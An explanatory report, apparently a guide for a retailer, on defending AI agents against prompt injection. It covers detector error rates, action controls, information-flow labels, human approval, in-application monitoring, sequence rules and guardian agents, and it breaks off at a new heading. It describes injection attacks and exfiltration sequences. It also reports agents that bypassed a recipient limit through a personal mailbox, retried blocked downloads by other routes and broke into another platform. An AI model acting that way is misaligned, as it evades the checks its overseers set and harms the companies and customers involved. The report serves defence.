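| Llama Guard 4 | 72.0% | 0.1% |
| PromptGuard (checks prompts only) | 53.5% | 0.6% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 39.6% | 2.2% |

GuardrailAgent performed best, but it took 6.8 seconds to check a prompt and another 3.6 seconds to check an answer, at a cost of up to $0.009. It also raised some false alarms over harmless role-play. For example, it flagged a request to act as a software engineer who mentors interns because the request resembled a stored jailbreak about a "Coding Mentor".

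The low false positive rates are also a poor guide to how often these tools would flag a buyer's own harmless text. ChatGPT wrote the harmless prompts, so they are tidier than customers' emails. PromptGuard flagged only 0.6% of them, but what seems to be the same 2024 version flagged 31.9% of the harmless tool results from AgentDojo in Liu's test. That difference is too large to ignore, even though Liu used a more sensitive score.

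Many developers do not publish a usable false positive rate for their defences. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) compared six published defences and found such a rate for only three, each measured under different conditions.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Test sets contain roughly as many attacks as harmless texts, but real traffic is almost entirely harmless. Suppose a company screens one million requests, of which 100 are attacks, using a detector that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests.

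- Real alarms: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- False alarms: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999
- Share of alarms that are real: 95 ÷ (95 + 9,999) = 0.9%

Fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. The support assistant makes about 8,000 model requests a day, or a million in about four months. Staff would see 80 false alarms a day and, on average, less than one real one. They would probably stop reading the alarms carefully by the second month.

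By the same arithmetic, a screening model's published precision (the share of its alarms that are real) would fall in traffic where attacks are rarer than in the test. In TRACE, 92% of PolyGuard-8B's alarms on prompts were real. With the same error rates but only 100 attacks in a million requests, only about one alarm in 1,000 would be real.

Lowering the false positive rate helps far more than catching the last few attacks. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives an example with 100 attacks in 100,000 interactions and a defence that stops 90% of them. Cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% raises the share of alarms that are real from 8.3% to 47.4%. Stopping every attack instead would raise it only to 9.1%.

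One way to do this is to screen everything with one detector, then check only the items it flags with a slower, better one. The table uses the same million requests and assumes that the second detector also catches 95% of the attacks it receives.

| Arrangement | Attacks flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Second check wrongly confirms 1% of false alarms | 90 | 100 | 47% |
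| Second check wrongly confirms 20% of false alarms | 90 | 2,000 | 4% |
| One detector, on refund requests only | 76 | 499 | 13% |

The second row is based on the optimistic assumption that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. The harmless texts that reach the second check are the ones that resemble attacks, so a similar detector will often flag them too, as in the third row. A judge that also receives the user's request is less likely to repeat the mistake. Either way, the second check can only remove alarms, so missed attacks rise from five to ten.

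The last row shows the results of using a single detector to screen only requests that involve a refund. We assume that these make up 50,000 of the million requests and include 80 of the 100 attacks. Screening only these requests makes each alarm much more likely to be real, but leaves the other 20 attacks unchecked.

Some systems instead send the second check every text with a middling first score, including texts that the first detector would have passed. This can recover missed attacks, but the added delay depends on how many texts get middling scores. The developers of one such system, MCP-Guard, say that less than 10% of traffic needs the slow check. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence* measured a similar system and found that more than three times that share needed it. With a 9.8-second judge like the one that Islam and colleagues timed, checking a tenth of requests adds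 about one second to the average request, and checking a third adds more than three seconds.

What an alarm triggers matters as much as how often it is right. A precision of 4% is terrible if the alarm deletes the email, but it may be acceptable if the alarm only sends a proposed refund to a member of staff for approval. Staff would then do 24 unnecessary reviews for each theft they stopped.

### Measuring errors on private traffic

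A company can easily count how many messages its detector blocks, but as Pal and colleagues point out, the block rate doesn't measure how often the detector is wrong. A rise in blocked messages might mean more attacks or more mistakes. To tell which, someone has to determine whether individual messages should have been blocked.

Missed attacks are especially hard to count. In the example of one million requests, five attacks get through among almost 990,000 harmless requests. A reviewer who read 1,000 of the requests that got through, chosen at random, would have about a 0.5% chance of finding an attack.

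Uber uses a stronger model to narrow down which messages staff review. The model assesses a sample of messages without access to the detector's decisions. Staff then review the cases where the two disagree, along with a sample where they agree. New policies first run in shadow mode, where they check real traffic without blocking anything.

This requires permission to read the traffic, which many companies lack. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) lists privacy policies, customer contracts and promises not to retain data among the obstacles. Many commercial detectors add another by returning only a verdict, with no score to show which decisions were close.

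Faulkner and colleagues at Microsoft developed CorrectGuard, which uses a separate model to predict whether each of a detector's decisions is correct. In the most successful version, the model receives the text, the detector's decision and ten labelled examples from public datasets. No person reads the customer's text. To imitate unfamiliar traffic, the researchers used 13 datasets and always tested on one they had kept out of the preparation.

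A separate model judged whether the decisions of three detectors were correct. The detectors were right between 58% and 69% of the time, so assuming that every decision was correct would give the same accuracy. The separate model's accuracy was up to 84% for the weakest detector, Granite Guardian, and between 76% and 83% for the other two.

CorrectGuard is more useful for sorting decisions than for grading a detector. Versions that produce a probability were often over- or underconfident on unfamiliar data, so a company cannot average the probabilities to estimate its detector's accuracy. It can use them to rank decisions, accept those most likely to be correct and send the rest to a stronger check. If the company tolerates errors in 15% of the decisions it accepts, the best versions let it accept between 37.5% and 52% of all decisions, depending on the detector, so about half or more would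 still need the stronger check. That share could be quite different on ordinary traffic, since only one of the 13 datasets consists entirely of harmless text.

Some privacy rules forbid even another model from reading the text. For these cases, Faulkner and colleagues removed personal data with Presidio and turned the rest into a string of bits with random noise. Most of the benefit disappeared. Accuracy changed by between −0.5 and +3.1 percentage points compared with trusting every decision. The retailer keeps its prompts for 90 days and would learn more by having two staff members label a few thousand of its own emails, if its privacy notice allows this.

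## The case for checking actions instead of words

Some attacks will get past a content detector, however well a company tunes it. Supporters of action controls therefore assume that attackers will sometimes fool the model, and they limit what a fooled model can do. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, call prompt injection in an agent with tools "an authorization problem, not a content problem". An email that demands a refund on someone else's order does no harm until the application pays. Before that happens, the retailer only has to decide whether this customer may have this refund, and it can do so from its order records without knowing whether the email was an attack.

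Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, which builds agent security tools on this principle, so they have a commercial interest in it. But university researchers, Microsoft and Google DeepMind have developed defences of the same kind. These defences enforce rules in ordinary software around the model, because the model cannot reliably separate instructions from data.

### Reference monitors and least privilege

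The idea is much older than language models. In a 1972 study for the US Air Force, James Anderson described a reference monitor, a component that checks every access to a system against a policy. Narisetty and colleagues list its three requirements:

- It is always invoked. If the support assistant can reach the payment provider by a route that skips the check, the check is worth little.
- It is tamperproof. No email, and no output from the model, can change the rules.
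- It is small enough to verify. An engineer can read a short program that compares an order number and an amount, and confirm that it works. Nobody can do that with a language model that judges refunds.

Least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975, means giving a program only the permissions its task needs. The retailer's assistant breaks this principle because it can delete emails.

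### Rules for each tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) applies least privilege to individual tool calls. A Progent policy is a list of rules that each allow or forbid a tool under certain conditions. When the agent proposes a call, Progent tests that tool's "forbid" rules before its "allow" rules. The first rule whose conditions match decides the outcome. If none matches, Progent refuses the call.

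A policy for the retailer's refund and email tools could follow the same structure. Before the model reads an email, the application looks up SENDER and OPEN ORDERS. SENDER is the customer's email address, which the mail server has verified. OPEN ORDERS lists that customer's unrefunded orders from the last 60 days, with the price of each.

1. Forbid a refund if the order is not in OPEN ORDERS. Return an error.
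2. Forbid a refund above $200. Ask a manager.
3. Allow a refund if it is no more than the price of the order and goes to the card that paid for it.
4. Allow an email if its only recipient is SENDER.
5. Refuse any other call to these tools.

For the broken kettle, the model proposes a refund of $45 on order 5512. The order is on the list and the amount is below $200, so neither "forbid" rule applies. Rule 3 allows the call, the payment goes through, and the application removes the order from the list.

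Suppose another email hides an instruction to refund $180 on order 7730, which belongs to someone else. The model follows the instruction and proposes the refund. The amount is below the limit, but the order is not in OPEN ORDERS, so rule 1 blocks the call. The assistant receives an error and can still answer the rest of the email. Deleting an email needs no separate rule because rule 5 covers it.

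The application has to fill in OPEN ORDERS from the database. If the model supplied the list, a malicious email could cause it to add an order.

Progent can also have a language model write the policy for each task. This suits requests that nobody can plan for, such as an employee asking an agent to carry out the to-do list in a colleague's email. The first policy allows only a search for that email. When the list turns out to include posting a summary to Slack, the model proposes an update. A solver, a program that can prove logical statements, checks whether the new policy would allow any call that the old one refused. If it would, the update needs approval; otherwise it takes effect automatically. An attacker who fools the model into proposing a broader policy therefore still needs approval for it.

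This automatic method relies on the person making the request being honest. That is a reasonable assumption for most staff who use the chat window, but the support mailbox receives requests from strangers, so the retailer should write the mailbox rules itself.

### Tracking where data came from

Progent's rules check the details of a call without tracking where those details came from. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that labels every piece of data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. When the assistant combines two pieces, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people who could read both may read it.

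Suppose purchasing staff and support managers may read a supplier contract, while a customer and the same support managers may read that customer's order record. Only the support managers may read a text that draws on both, so FIDES would block an email sending it to the customer. Labels that record who may read the data can therefore stop some leaks without any check on the wording.

FIDES could handle the kettle email as follows:

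1. The mailbox tool returns the email with an untrusted label.
2. FIDES stores the text in a variable. The planner, the model that chooses tool calls, sees only the variable's name.
3. The planner asks a quarantined model, which has no tools, whether the email reports a damaged product. FIDES restricts the answer to yes or no.
4. The planner reads the answer and proposes a refund.
5. FIDES compares the labels with the policy before the call runs.

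Normally, the policy blocks an important action if untrusted text influenced the decision. A company can make an exception for a yes-or-no answer, which is too short to contain an attacker's instructions. The planner can also open the variable and read the whole email, but its conversation then becomes untrusted and FIDES blocks important actions from then on.

The attacker can still influence the "yes", and the order number still comes from the email, so the retailer would also need rule 1.

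### Planning before reading

Google DeepMind's CaMeL separates planning from untrusted data more strictly. Willison (2025) welcomed it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, after two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress" towards a robust solution.

As TechSpot explains, a privileged model writes the plan as a program in a restricted form of Python, without seeing raw emails or documents. A quarantined model reads the emails and documents but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program and tracks the origin of each value. If a sensitive step depends on untrusted data, the interpreter can block it or ask the user.

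For a question about a late delivery, the program might fetch the email, have the quarantined model extract the order number, look up the delivery date and send a reply. An instruction hidden in the email can't add a refund, because the program has no refund step, but it can still corrupt a value the program uses. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives an example in which the quarantined model copies private notes into a reply and the program sends it. The interpreter can block that reply if the notes and everything derived from them are labeled.

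CaMeL gives up some flexibility. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) points out that a CaMeL plan cannot depend on what the tools return, whereas the FIDES planner can choose to look at those results.

### Results against fixed attacks

The main results come from AgentDojo and from Agent Security Bench (ASB), which covers ten kinds of agent. The CaMeL figures come from its developers, as quoted by Narisetty and colleagues.

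| Defence and benchmark | Successful attacks without and with the defence | Tasks completed without and with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Progent, AgentDojo | 39.9% and 1.0% | Little change |
| Progent, ASB | 70.3% and 3.9% | Little change |
| FIDES, AgentDojo | 152 attacks and none | 70–99% and 41–59%, depending on the setting |
| CaMeL, AgentDojo | None with CaMeL | 84% and 77% |

The tests used different models, so readers cannot use the table to rank the three systems. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens, which would nearly triple the retailer's model bill.

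Shi and colleagues obtained Progent's results while automatically approving every broader policy, to imitate a careless user. When a careful person reviewed the policies instead, no AgentDojo attack succeeded. Most of the attacks that still worked on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

FIDES stopped every attack but completed far fewer tasks. Costa and colleagues found that most of the failures were intentional. Many banking tasks, for example, require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy prevents. Other failures occurred because the model misused variables, and a better model helped. On travel tasks, completion rose from 41% with GPT-4o to 68% with o1, and today's models are much stronger than either.

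Kolluri and colleagues, also mostly at Microsoft, argue that such comparisons are unfair to FIDES because real agents often ask a person before any important action, while the undefended agents in these tests needed no approval. They instead counted how many approvals an agent would need. Basic label tracking cut that number by a factor of up to 1.5 without lowering task completion. An agent that knew the policy and planned with it in mind cut it by a factor of up to 1.9.

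AgentDojo may still make these defences look more practical than they are. Only 6 of its 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan along the way (*AgentDyn*, 2026), so holding the agent to its first plan does little to lower its score. The attacks were also fixed in advance, although Progent has since held up in a small independent test against an attack designed to evade it.

### Machine-checked policies for customer service

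*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested action controls on work much like the retailer's. Its policies are written in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Before each tool call, LEANGUARD fetches the relevant facts from the live database, such as who owns the order, along with a record of earlier calls. It refuses the call if the call breaks a rule or a fact is missing.

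In one example, an instruction hidden in a tool's output tells the agent to charge a price difference to an attacker's gift card. LEANGUARD blocks this because the card isn't on the customer's account and the customer hasn't confirmed the exchange.

The researchers proved that LEANGUARD allows a call only when the policy, read as a logical formula, permits it. The proof doesn't show that the company wrote the right policy or that the database is accurate.

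The researchers tested five Qwen models on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench with simulated retail, airline and telecom customers. For comparison, they tried Progent and ToolSafe, which reviews each call and gives the agent feedback.

| Guardrail | Conversations with a forbidden action | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 72.7% |
| ToolSafe | 1.6% | 71.6% |
| Progent | 2.6% | 66.9% |
| LEANGUARD | 0.0% | 68.9% |
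| LEANGUARD, with reasons for each refusal | 0.0% | 70.9% |

LEANGUARD's violation rate was guaranteed to be zero because the researchers counted violations with the same rules that LEANGUARD enforces. The differences between the other three violation rates could be due to chance. Progent's result is also weak evidence of how well it resists attacks, because these customers were not attackers. Progent also used policies from a language model, while LEANGUARD used rules that people had reviewed.

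Task completion fell mainly in retail, from 73.9% to 65.3%, or to 66.0% when LEANGUARD gave its reasons. Part of this loss was probably avoidable, because 158 of the calls blocked across the LEANGUARD runs broke a rule against modifying an order more than once, which was stricter than the benchmark's own policy. A company that adopts such controls should look for overly strict rules before it accepts the loss as necessary for security.

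On DTap, a second benchmark that did include attacks, LEANGUARD cut the success rate of direct prompt injection from 57.9% to 5.9%. But the researchers had given the agents permission only to read data, so completion of harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. For telecom agents, which rarely needed to change anything, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4% with no loss of completed tasks. This protection can therefore work with little loss of usefulness for an assistant that only answers questions, but one that issues refunds needs carefully chosen permissions.

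### Identities, keys and sandboxes

Rules like these only work if the agent can't go around them. Progent can run as a proxy, a separate server between the agent and its tools, but this version doesn't cover tools built into the agent. At the retailer, a compromised component could take the payment key from the assistant and call the provider directly, so the monitor should hold that key instead.

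The assistant also needs its own account, shared with no employee or other agent. Staff can then tell from the logs which agent made a call, and suspend that agent without locking anyone else out. When the assistant uses an employee's rights in the chat window, the monitor should allow only actions that the employee and the assistant are each permitted to take.

Short-lived credentials limit the damage from theft. After approving the $45 refund, the monitor could request a key that works once, for that order and amount, and expires after five minutes. Similarly, each permission in Sankar and colleagues' DTap tests names the user, the resource, the operation, the destination, a maximum amount and a validity period. If the payment provider offers only broad, permanent keys, the monitor has to enforce these limits itself and becomes a more valuable target for attackers.

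Some actions are too open-ended for rules. LEANGUARD refused 2,728 general shell commands, which are typed instructions to a computer's operating system, because it could not determine what they would do. Such actions are better run in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a program can reach only the files and network addresses it has been given. If the retailer's assistant ran code to read customers' spreadsheets, a sandbox with no network access would stop malicious code from sending data out, but the assistant could still email the same data because the email tool works outside the sandbox.

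### Human approval

A person can review the tool calls that are too risky to allow automatically and too useful to forbid. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of GitHub Copilot Chat in Microsoft's code editor, which reads files on its own but asks the user to approve other calls.

Approval works badly if people have to give it constantly. Suppose 200 of the retailer's 2,000 daily emails lead to a refund, and a proper review takes two minutes. Reviewing every refund would take almost seven hours a day, and staff would soon click "approve" without reading. If only 15 of those refunds exceed $200, reviewing just those would take half an hour.

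Companies can also ask for approval at a better moment. Kolluri and colleagues describe an email with ten tasks that each need an important tool call. An agent can ask the user to approve all ten calls, or to confirm once that the email is trustworthy. Confirming once saves nine interruptions, but a mistake exposes everything the agent does with that email. A single confirmation would be a poor choice for emails from strangers, because staff could easily miss a hidden instruction.

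The approval should cover one exact action. In LEANGUARD, a confirmation applies to a single call with specific details, and the agent can use it only once. The manager should also see the order and amount as the database records them, because a fooled model could write a misleading summary.

### Objections to action controls

Someone has to write the policy. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that people make mistakes when writing them by hand. *AGENTGUARDIAN* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) attempts to learn the rules from harmless runs of two applications. The system caught 18 of 20 violations but wrongly refused 10% of harmless runs. With only ten examples to learn from, it produced one rule that accepted practically any text. *CapLite* (2026) derives its policy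 from the tools' descriptions and asks the user when a recipient's address appears only in a tool's result.

Writing the rules by hand is manageable for a narrow job. Sankar and colleagues needed 45 rules for the 43 tools in their three customer-service settings. They drafted the rules with AI and corrected them by hand. The retailer already has a refund policy to start from. Writing rules for a general office assistant is much harder, because nobody can list its legitimate tasks in advance.

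Wrong labels are a danger for FIDES and CaMeL. Narisetty and colleagues warn that a user may paste in an attacker's text, which the system treats as the user's own. They also note that FIDES treats unlabelled data as trusted by default. Costa and colleagues' test could not reveal such mistakes, because they marked as untrusted every field that the benchmark's attacks used. A real company doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will choose. The retailer could easily label its whole shared drive as trusted and forget that suppliers write the product manuals. Treating unlabelled data as untrusted is safer, but it will block more legitimate work.

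Other attacks stay within the rules. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) describes a list of approved accounts that blocks payments to strangers but not a second payment to a company on the list. A dishonest customer could likewise use a hidden instruction to get a refund for a working kettle. The policy would allow the refund, but she could get back only what she paid, once, on her own card. She could try the same lie on a human agent, so the retailer can treat it as ordinary refund fraud.

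Harmful text is the most serious gap. DTap includes attacks that succeed through the wording of an answer alone, and with LEANGUARD their success rate fell only from 41.0% to 30.2%. In the seven of DTap's 14 domains that the researchers tested, 289 attacks succeeded despite LEANGUARD, but LEANGUARD didn't allow a call that changed data in any of them. The harm came from the agents' answers, which included false bill amounts and requests for passport or card details under a pretext. An email from the retailer's assistant asking a customer for her card number would satisfy rule 4, because it goes only to SENDER. The retailer would still need a content detector on outgoing messages to stop it.

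## The case for watching agents inside applications and on employees' computers

The retailer can put a gateway, a content detector and action controls around its support assistant because its own engineers built it. It has less freedom to do this with agents it buys. Suppose the purchasing team drafts letters to suppliers with Microsoft 365 Copilot, and the web developers use a coding agent on their laptops. Copilot reads the company's documents and writes the letters on Microsoft's servers, so that work never passes through the retailer's gateway. The coding agent may send its model requests through the gateway, but it runs commands on the laptop, and the gateway does not record what those commands did.

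The Hacker News' *Radio With No Radar* (2026) argues that companies should watch agents inside the applications where they work. Salesforce, Slack, Microsoft 365 and Workday now host agents. Each agent uses the application's features as its tools and the application's permission settings as its limits. An agent that reads customer records in Salesforce and comments on a case there sends nothing through a gateway. OWASP's list of risks for agent skills, which are add-on abilities, describes a similar problem in which outside scanners can't get to a skill, and calls this an "unreachable skill".

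The article compares this with the history of firewalls, which used to judge traffic by its source, destination and port. Inspection moved up to the application when malicious traffic began to look legitimate by those measures, but this time another company owns the application.

*ReLeak* (Touil, 2026) reports that the security company Cato Networks found three ways for an email to make Copilot leak company data before anyone had opened it. Only Microsoft could fix these flaws, and it has patched all three. A customer's gateway probably could not have stopped the attacks.

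### Who makes the argument, and with what figures

The article has no named author, but it appears to come from Reco, which sells software for monitoring agents inside business applications. Its image file carries Reco's name, and Reco's chief technology officer makes much the same argument, with the same Salesforce and Workday examples, in *Claudeforce Makes One Thing Clear* (Shapira, 2026).

Only some of the claims rest on counts. Workday reports that AI drives more than a quarter of the value of its new annual contracts, and Shapira adds that over 5,500 customers run at least one of its agents. These figures show that agents inside applications are common, but not whether they are more common than agents that companies host themselves. The Hacker News gives no count for its claims that most agents never touch a company's gateway and that self-hosted agents are the smallest and slowest-growing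 group. Shapira estimates that over 95% of business AI use relies on live access to a company's existing systems, but presents this as a personal guess. Reco's *Agent Security* reports that the average enterprise has more than 500 cloud applications, 90% of them unmanaged. It doesn't explain how it got these figures, which cover all cloud software, not just AI.

There seems to be no independent figure for 2026 on how much company AI use goes unmonitored. A company can estimate its own share by comparing an inventory of its agents with its gateway logs.

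Gateway sellers also dispute how large the gap is. *What It Takes to Secure Claude Cowork Across the AI Enterprise*, from Palo Alto Networks, promises "full visibility" to companies that run Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, behind Palo Alto's gateway. So a gateway can cover some purchased agents, provided the maker lets customers choose how the agent's traffic is routed.

### The mass-email case

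The Hacker News describes an employee who asked an AI assistant to start an automated mass email, which failed because it hit a limit on recipients. The assistant was also connected to the employee's personal mailbox, so it offered to send the emails from there. The employee agreed without realising that this bypassed the approved system, and an unknown number of outsiders received the email from a personal account.

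Nobody had attacked the assistant, so a content detector would have had no malicious text to find. Human approval didn't help either. The remedy was a runtime rule that blocks any attempt to reach addresses at more than fifty external domains (the part of an email address after the @ sign) and tells the user what the tool is about to do.

That rule suits a company that emails other businesses. It would do little for the retailer, whose customers mostly use a few large email providers, because a message to 5,000 Gmail addresses reaches only one domain. The retailer would do better to limit the total number of recipients, counted across all the mailboxes the assistant can use. Disconnecting the personal mailbox would also have prevented the incident. The Hacker News does not name the company or the assistant, so outsiders can't check the account.

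### Logs, hooks, sensors and traces

A monitoring tool can draw on four kinds of record.

| Source | What it records | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Platform audit log | Actions in an application and the account that took them | May not distinguish the agent from the employee |
| Provider hook | An agent's action, often before it runs | Covers only the agents and actions that the provider supports |
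| Endpoint sensor | Programs, files and network connections on a computer | Misses agents on other companies' servers |
| Agent trace | The steps of a run in order, often with prompts and tool details | Loses steps if engineers set it up badly |

Shapira advises companies to check whether an application's audit logs list an agent's actions under the agent or under the person it acts for. If Copilot uses the purchasing manager's rights to delete a contract and only the manager appears in the log, an investigator can't tell which of them did it. Some connections use one shared account for everyone, so the log doesn't show which person the agent acted for.

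A hook is a point where the agent's software runs a check supplied by the customer. The Agent Security Index's *Agent runtime security & posture* lists CrowdStrike's Falcon Guardian, which combines hooks for five coding tools with a sensor on the computer. Hooks can stop an action before it happens, but only where the provider has built them. According to the same list, a product from Obsidian can allow an action, block it or require approval "where supported".

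Endpoint sensors work without the agent's cooperation. Reco objects that they detect programs but can't interpret an agent's behaviour. A sensor could record that the coding agent opened the file with the payment key, but not that it did so because of a hidden instruction.

Traces come closest to filling that gap. Engineers often produce them with OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. For the broken kettle, a trace could link the customer's email to the order lookup, the returns policy, the refund and the reply. Splunk's *Instrument your agentic application with OpenTelemetry Cisco AI Defense* tells engineers to turn on recording before the agent starts, or the trace will miss steps. Superagent, which has a rule language for monitoring agents, warns that an event recorded before an action shows only what the agent requested. Some integrations record only the request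 or only the result, so the retailer might not be able to tell from a trace whether a refund went through.

A complete trace is also another copy of customers' private data. *Arcjet launches runtime security to track and control AI agents in production* (Riley, 2026) describes a product that joins prompts, tool details and security decisions from separate sessions into one workflow per agent. Arcjet runs some checks, including its search for personal data, inside the customer's software, and customers can store the audit records themselves.

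The retailer could also store less. To enforce a rule about the order of actions, it needs to know that the assistant read a customer record and then sent an email, but it doesn't need the customer's address. The retailer might keep the list of actions for 90 days and delete the text after a week, although this would make older incidents harder to investigate.

### Dependence on the platform's owner

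Reco says its approach avoids new infrastructure. In *Posture tells you what an agent can reach*, Nakash (2026) argues that a gateway adds a point of failure and takes months to show benefits, whereas Reco enforces rules in the browser, the application and the endpoint. The retailer would have one less server to run but would rely more on interfaces that Microsoft, Google and others control.

Those companies can change the interfaces. *Google Requires AI Agents to Use MCP for Gmail Data in 2027* (Touil, 2026) reports that from 1 February 2027, Google will require AI agents to reach Gmail data through its own MCP servers instead of its older programming interface. A single official route may make agents easier to monitor, but Google decides what that route offers, and any agent or monitoring tool that depends on the older interface will need changes.

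Reco's own enforcement tools are also recent. In July 2026, its browser tool could show which AI services employees used but could not yet block them. Reco planned to make its analysis of prompts and tool calls generally available in October.

### Rules over several steps

Suppose a developer at the retailer asks the coding agent to fix the returns page. The agent reads the documentation of an outside software package, which contains a hidden instruction, and then does the following:

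1. It opens a configuration file that contains the payment key. The developer allows this because the agent needs the settings to test the page.
2. It converts some text to Base64. Developers do this all the time, for example to put small images in a web page.
3. It sends a request to a web address outside the company. It also does this whenever it downloads a package.

Each step is allowed, but together they suggest that the agent has disguised the payment key and sent it to a stranger.

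Cisco released Project Quarry in October 2026 to detect such sequences. *Cisco Open Sources Quarry to Catch AI Agent Attacks* (Townsend, 2026) describes it as a rule language for attacks that can be recognized only by looking at several harmless-looking actions together. One rule raises an alarm if an agent reads secrets and then makes an outside request within the next four steps, according to Goodtech's *Cisco publie Quarry en open source pour surveiller les agents d'IA*. Quarry turns each rule into a finite-state machine, a program that is always in one of a fixed set of states and moves between them when certain events occur.

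A machine for this rule could start in a waiting state. When the agent opens the configuration file, the machine becomes armed and starts a countdown from four, which drops by one with each later step. An outside request while the machine is armed triggers the alarm, and if the count runs out first, the machine returns to waiting. The coding agent makes its request two steps after opening the file, so the alarm goes off.

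An attacker who knew the rule could have the agent take five harmless steps before sending the key. A longer window would catch this but raise more false alarms. If each step a coding agent takes has an independent 5% chance of making an outside request, a harmless read of the file sets off the four-step rule 19% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴). With a 20-step window, that rises to 64%. Exempting addresses that developers use every day, such as the official package store, would remove many of these alarms.

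Quarry's rules can also combine the order of events with their meaning. For example, a rule might use a classifier to look for hidden instructions in an image, then check which tools the agent called afterwards. When a rule matches, Quarry returns the steps that triggered it so staff can review them. Quarry leaves blocking to other tools.

The evidence for Quarry is still thin. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ-агент выполнял разрешённые команды, а в итоге проник в чужую инфраструктуру*, reports that Cisco had not tested it on the real logs of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions, most of which looked ordinary. Cisco used the published timeline to work out where Quarry might have detected the attack, but this can't show how many false alarms the same rules would raise on a normal day.

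Quarry also competes with another open format, described in Help Net Security's *Agent Threat Rules*. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit and Cisco's AI Defense both use this format. Its rules address 78 of the 85 attack techniques in the SAFE-MCP catalogue, but that count doesn't measure how often they catch an attack.

### Harmless agents that behave like attackers

Sequence rules and other behavioural checks depend on a clear definition of normal behaviour, which coding agents make harder to establish. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* examined a week of alarms that coding agents set off on customers' Windows computers in June 2026. Rules against credential theft accounted for 56.2% of the hits on blocking rules. In one case, an agent decrypted login data stored in a browser, almost certainly to automate a browsing session.

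In another case, OpenAI's Codex tried to download Python from its official website using a Windows utility that attackers often misuse, so Sophos blocked the attempt. Codex tried several variations of the command and then switched to a second such utility, which Sophos also blocked.

The assistant in the mass-email case was persistent in the same way. A sequence rule could flag an agent that is refused and then pursues the same goal by another route. Such a rule would have flagged the mass email before it went out, but it would also have flagged the harmless Python download. Sophos concludes that its engineers should adjust some rules for known agents and leave others alone, because some actions are risky whoever takes them. Sophos calls the data a first pass. The percentages are shares of alarms, so they don't show how often an ordinary coding agent causes one.

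The retailer's support assistant has a narrower job, so its normal behaviour is easier to learn. It issues about 200 refunds a day, or roughly eight an hour. A jump to forty an hour would be worth investigating, though it might have an innocent cause, such as a faulty batch of kettles.

### Guardian agents

Gartner (2025) uses the term "guardian agents" for AI that supervises other AI, and describes three uses. Reviewers check what an AI system writes, monitors track its actions so that people or other AI can follow up, and protectors adjust or block actions and permissions while the system is running. At the retailer, a reviewer could catch a reply that asks a customer for her card number, a monitor could report the jump in refunds, and a protector could hold the next refund.

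Gartner argues that people can't keep up with the mistakes and attacks in systems where many agents interact at high speed. It forecasts that guardian agents will make up at least 10 to 15% of the agentic AI market by 2030. This forecast is about spending, and Gartner made it when few companies had much experience with agents. In Gartner's May 2025 webinar poll of 147 chief information officers and other IT leaders, 24% had deployed a few agents and 4% had deployed more than a dozen.

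A guardian model can also be fooled. An email that tells the assistant to issue a refund could include a second message, written for the guardian, claiming that a manager has approved it. Showing the guardian only the order records would reduce this risk, but if the records are enough to decide whether the refund is allowed, an action control is cheaper. A guardian is more useful for judgements that nobody can write as a rule, such as whether a reply gives dangerous advice, but to make them it has to read text that could contain such a message.

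### Alerting, pausing and revoking access

Suppose a guardian checks the assistant's work on all 2,000 daily emails and wrongly flags 0.5% of them. If it can only alert staff, they have ten extra alerts to read each day. If it can pause an action, ten customers wait longer. If it can revoke the assistant's access, it could shut down the support service ten times a day.

Cisco's *Glossary* for DefenseClaw separates the severity of a finding from the response, which can be to allow, warn, block or quarantine. This is useful because a severe finding may still be wrong. The possible theft of a payment key justifies holding the outbound request, but a person should check the evidence before cutting off the developer's agent.

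An alert alone often comes too late because the retailer may have paid the refund before anyone reads it. To pause an action, a tool must intercept it before it runs. HOL Guard, which runs on a developer's own computer, holds risky commands and any attempt to read secrets until the developer approves or blocks them. With Arcjet, the application can stop a call, ask a person or send the agent an explanation.

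Revoking an agent's access means cancelling the credentials it uses. Shapira warns that disabling an employee's account is not enough, because many agent credentials never pass through the company's single sign-on system. Connections between agents make this harder. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, notes that when one agent calls another, the trust between them may last only as long as the task, leaving no lasting token for staff to inspect. To stop a chain of agents, the retailer would have to cancel the credentials of each one.

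In November 2026, CrowdStrike added a "kill switch" that cuts off access to chosen AI models and suppliers. An agent that loses its model can't choose its next step, but its keys to other services may remain valid. The switch works at an AI gateway, so it would not stop the purchasing team's Copilot, whose traffic doesn't pass through the gateway.

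## The case for attacking one's own AI systems

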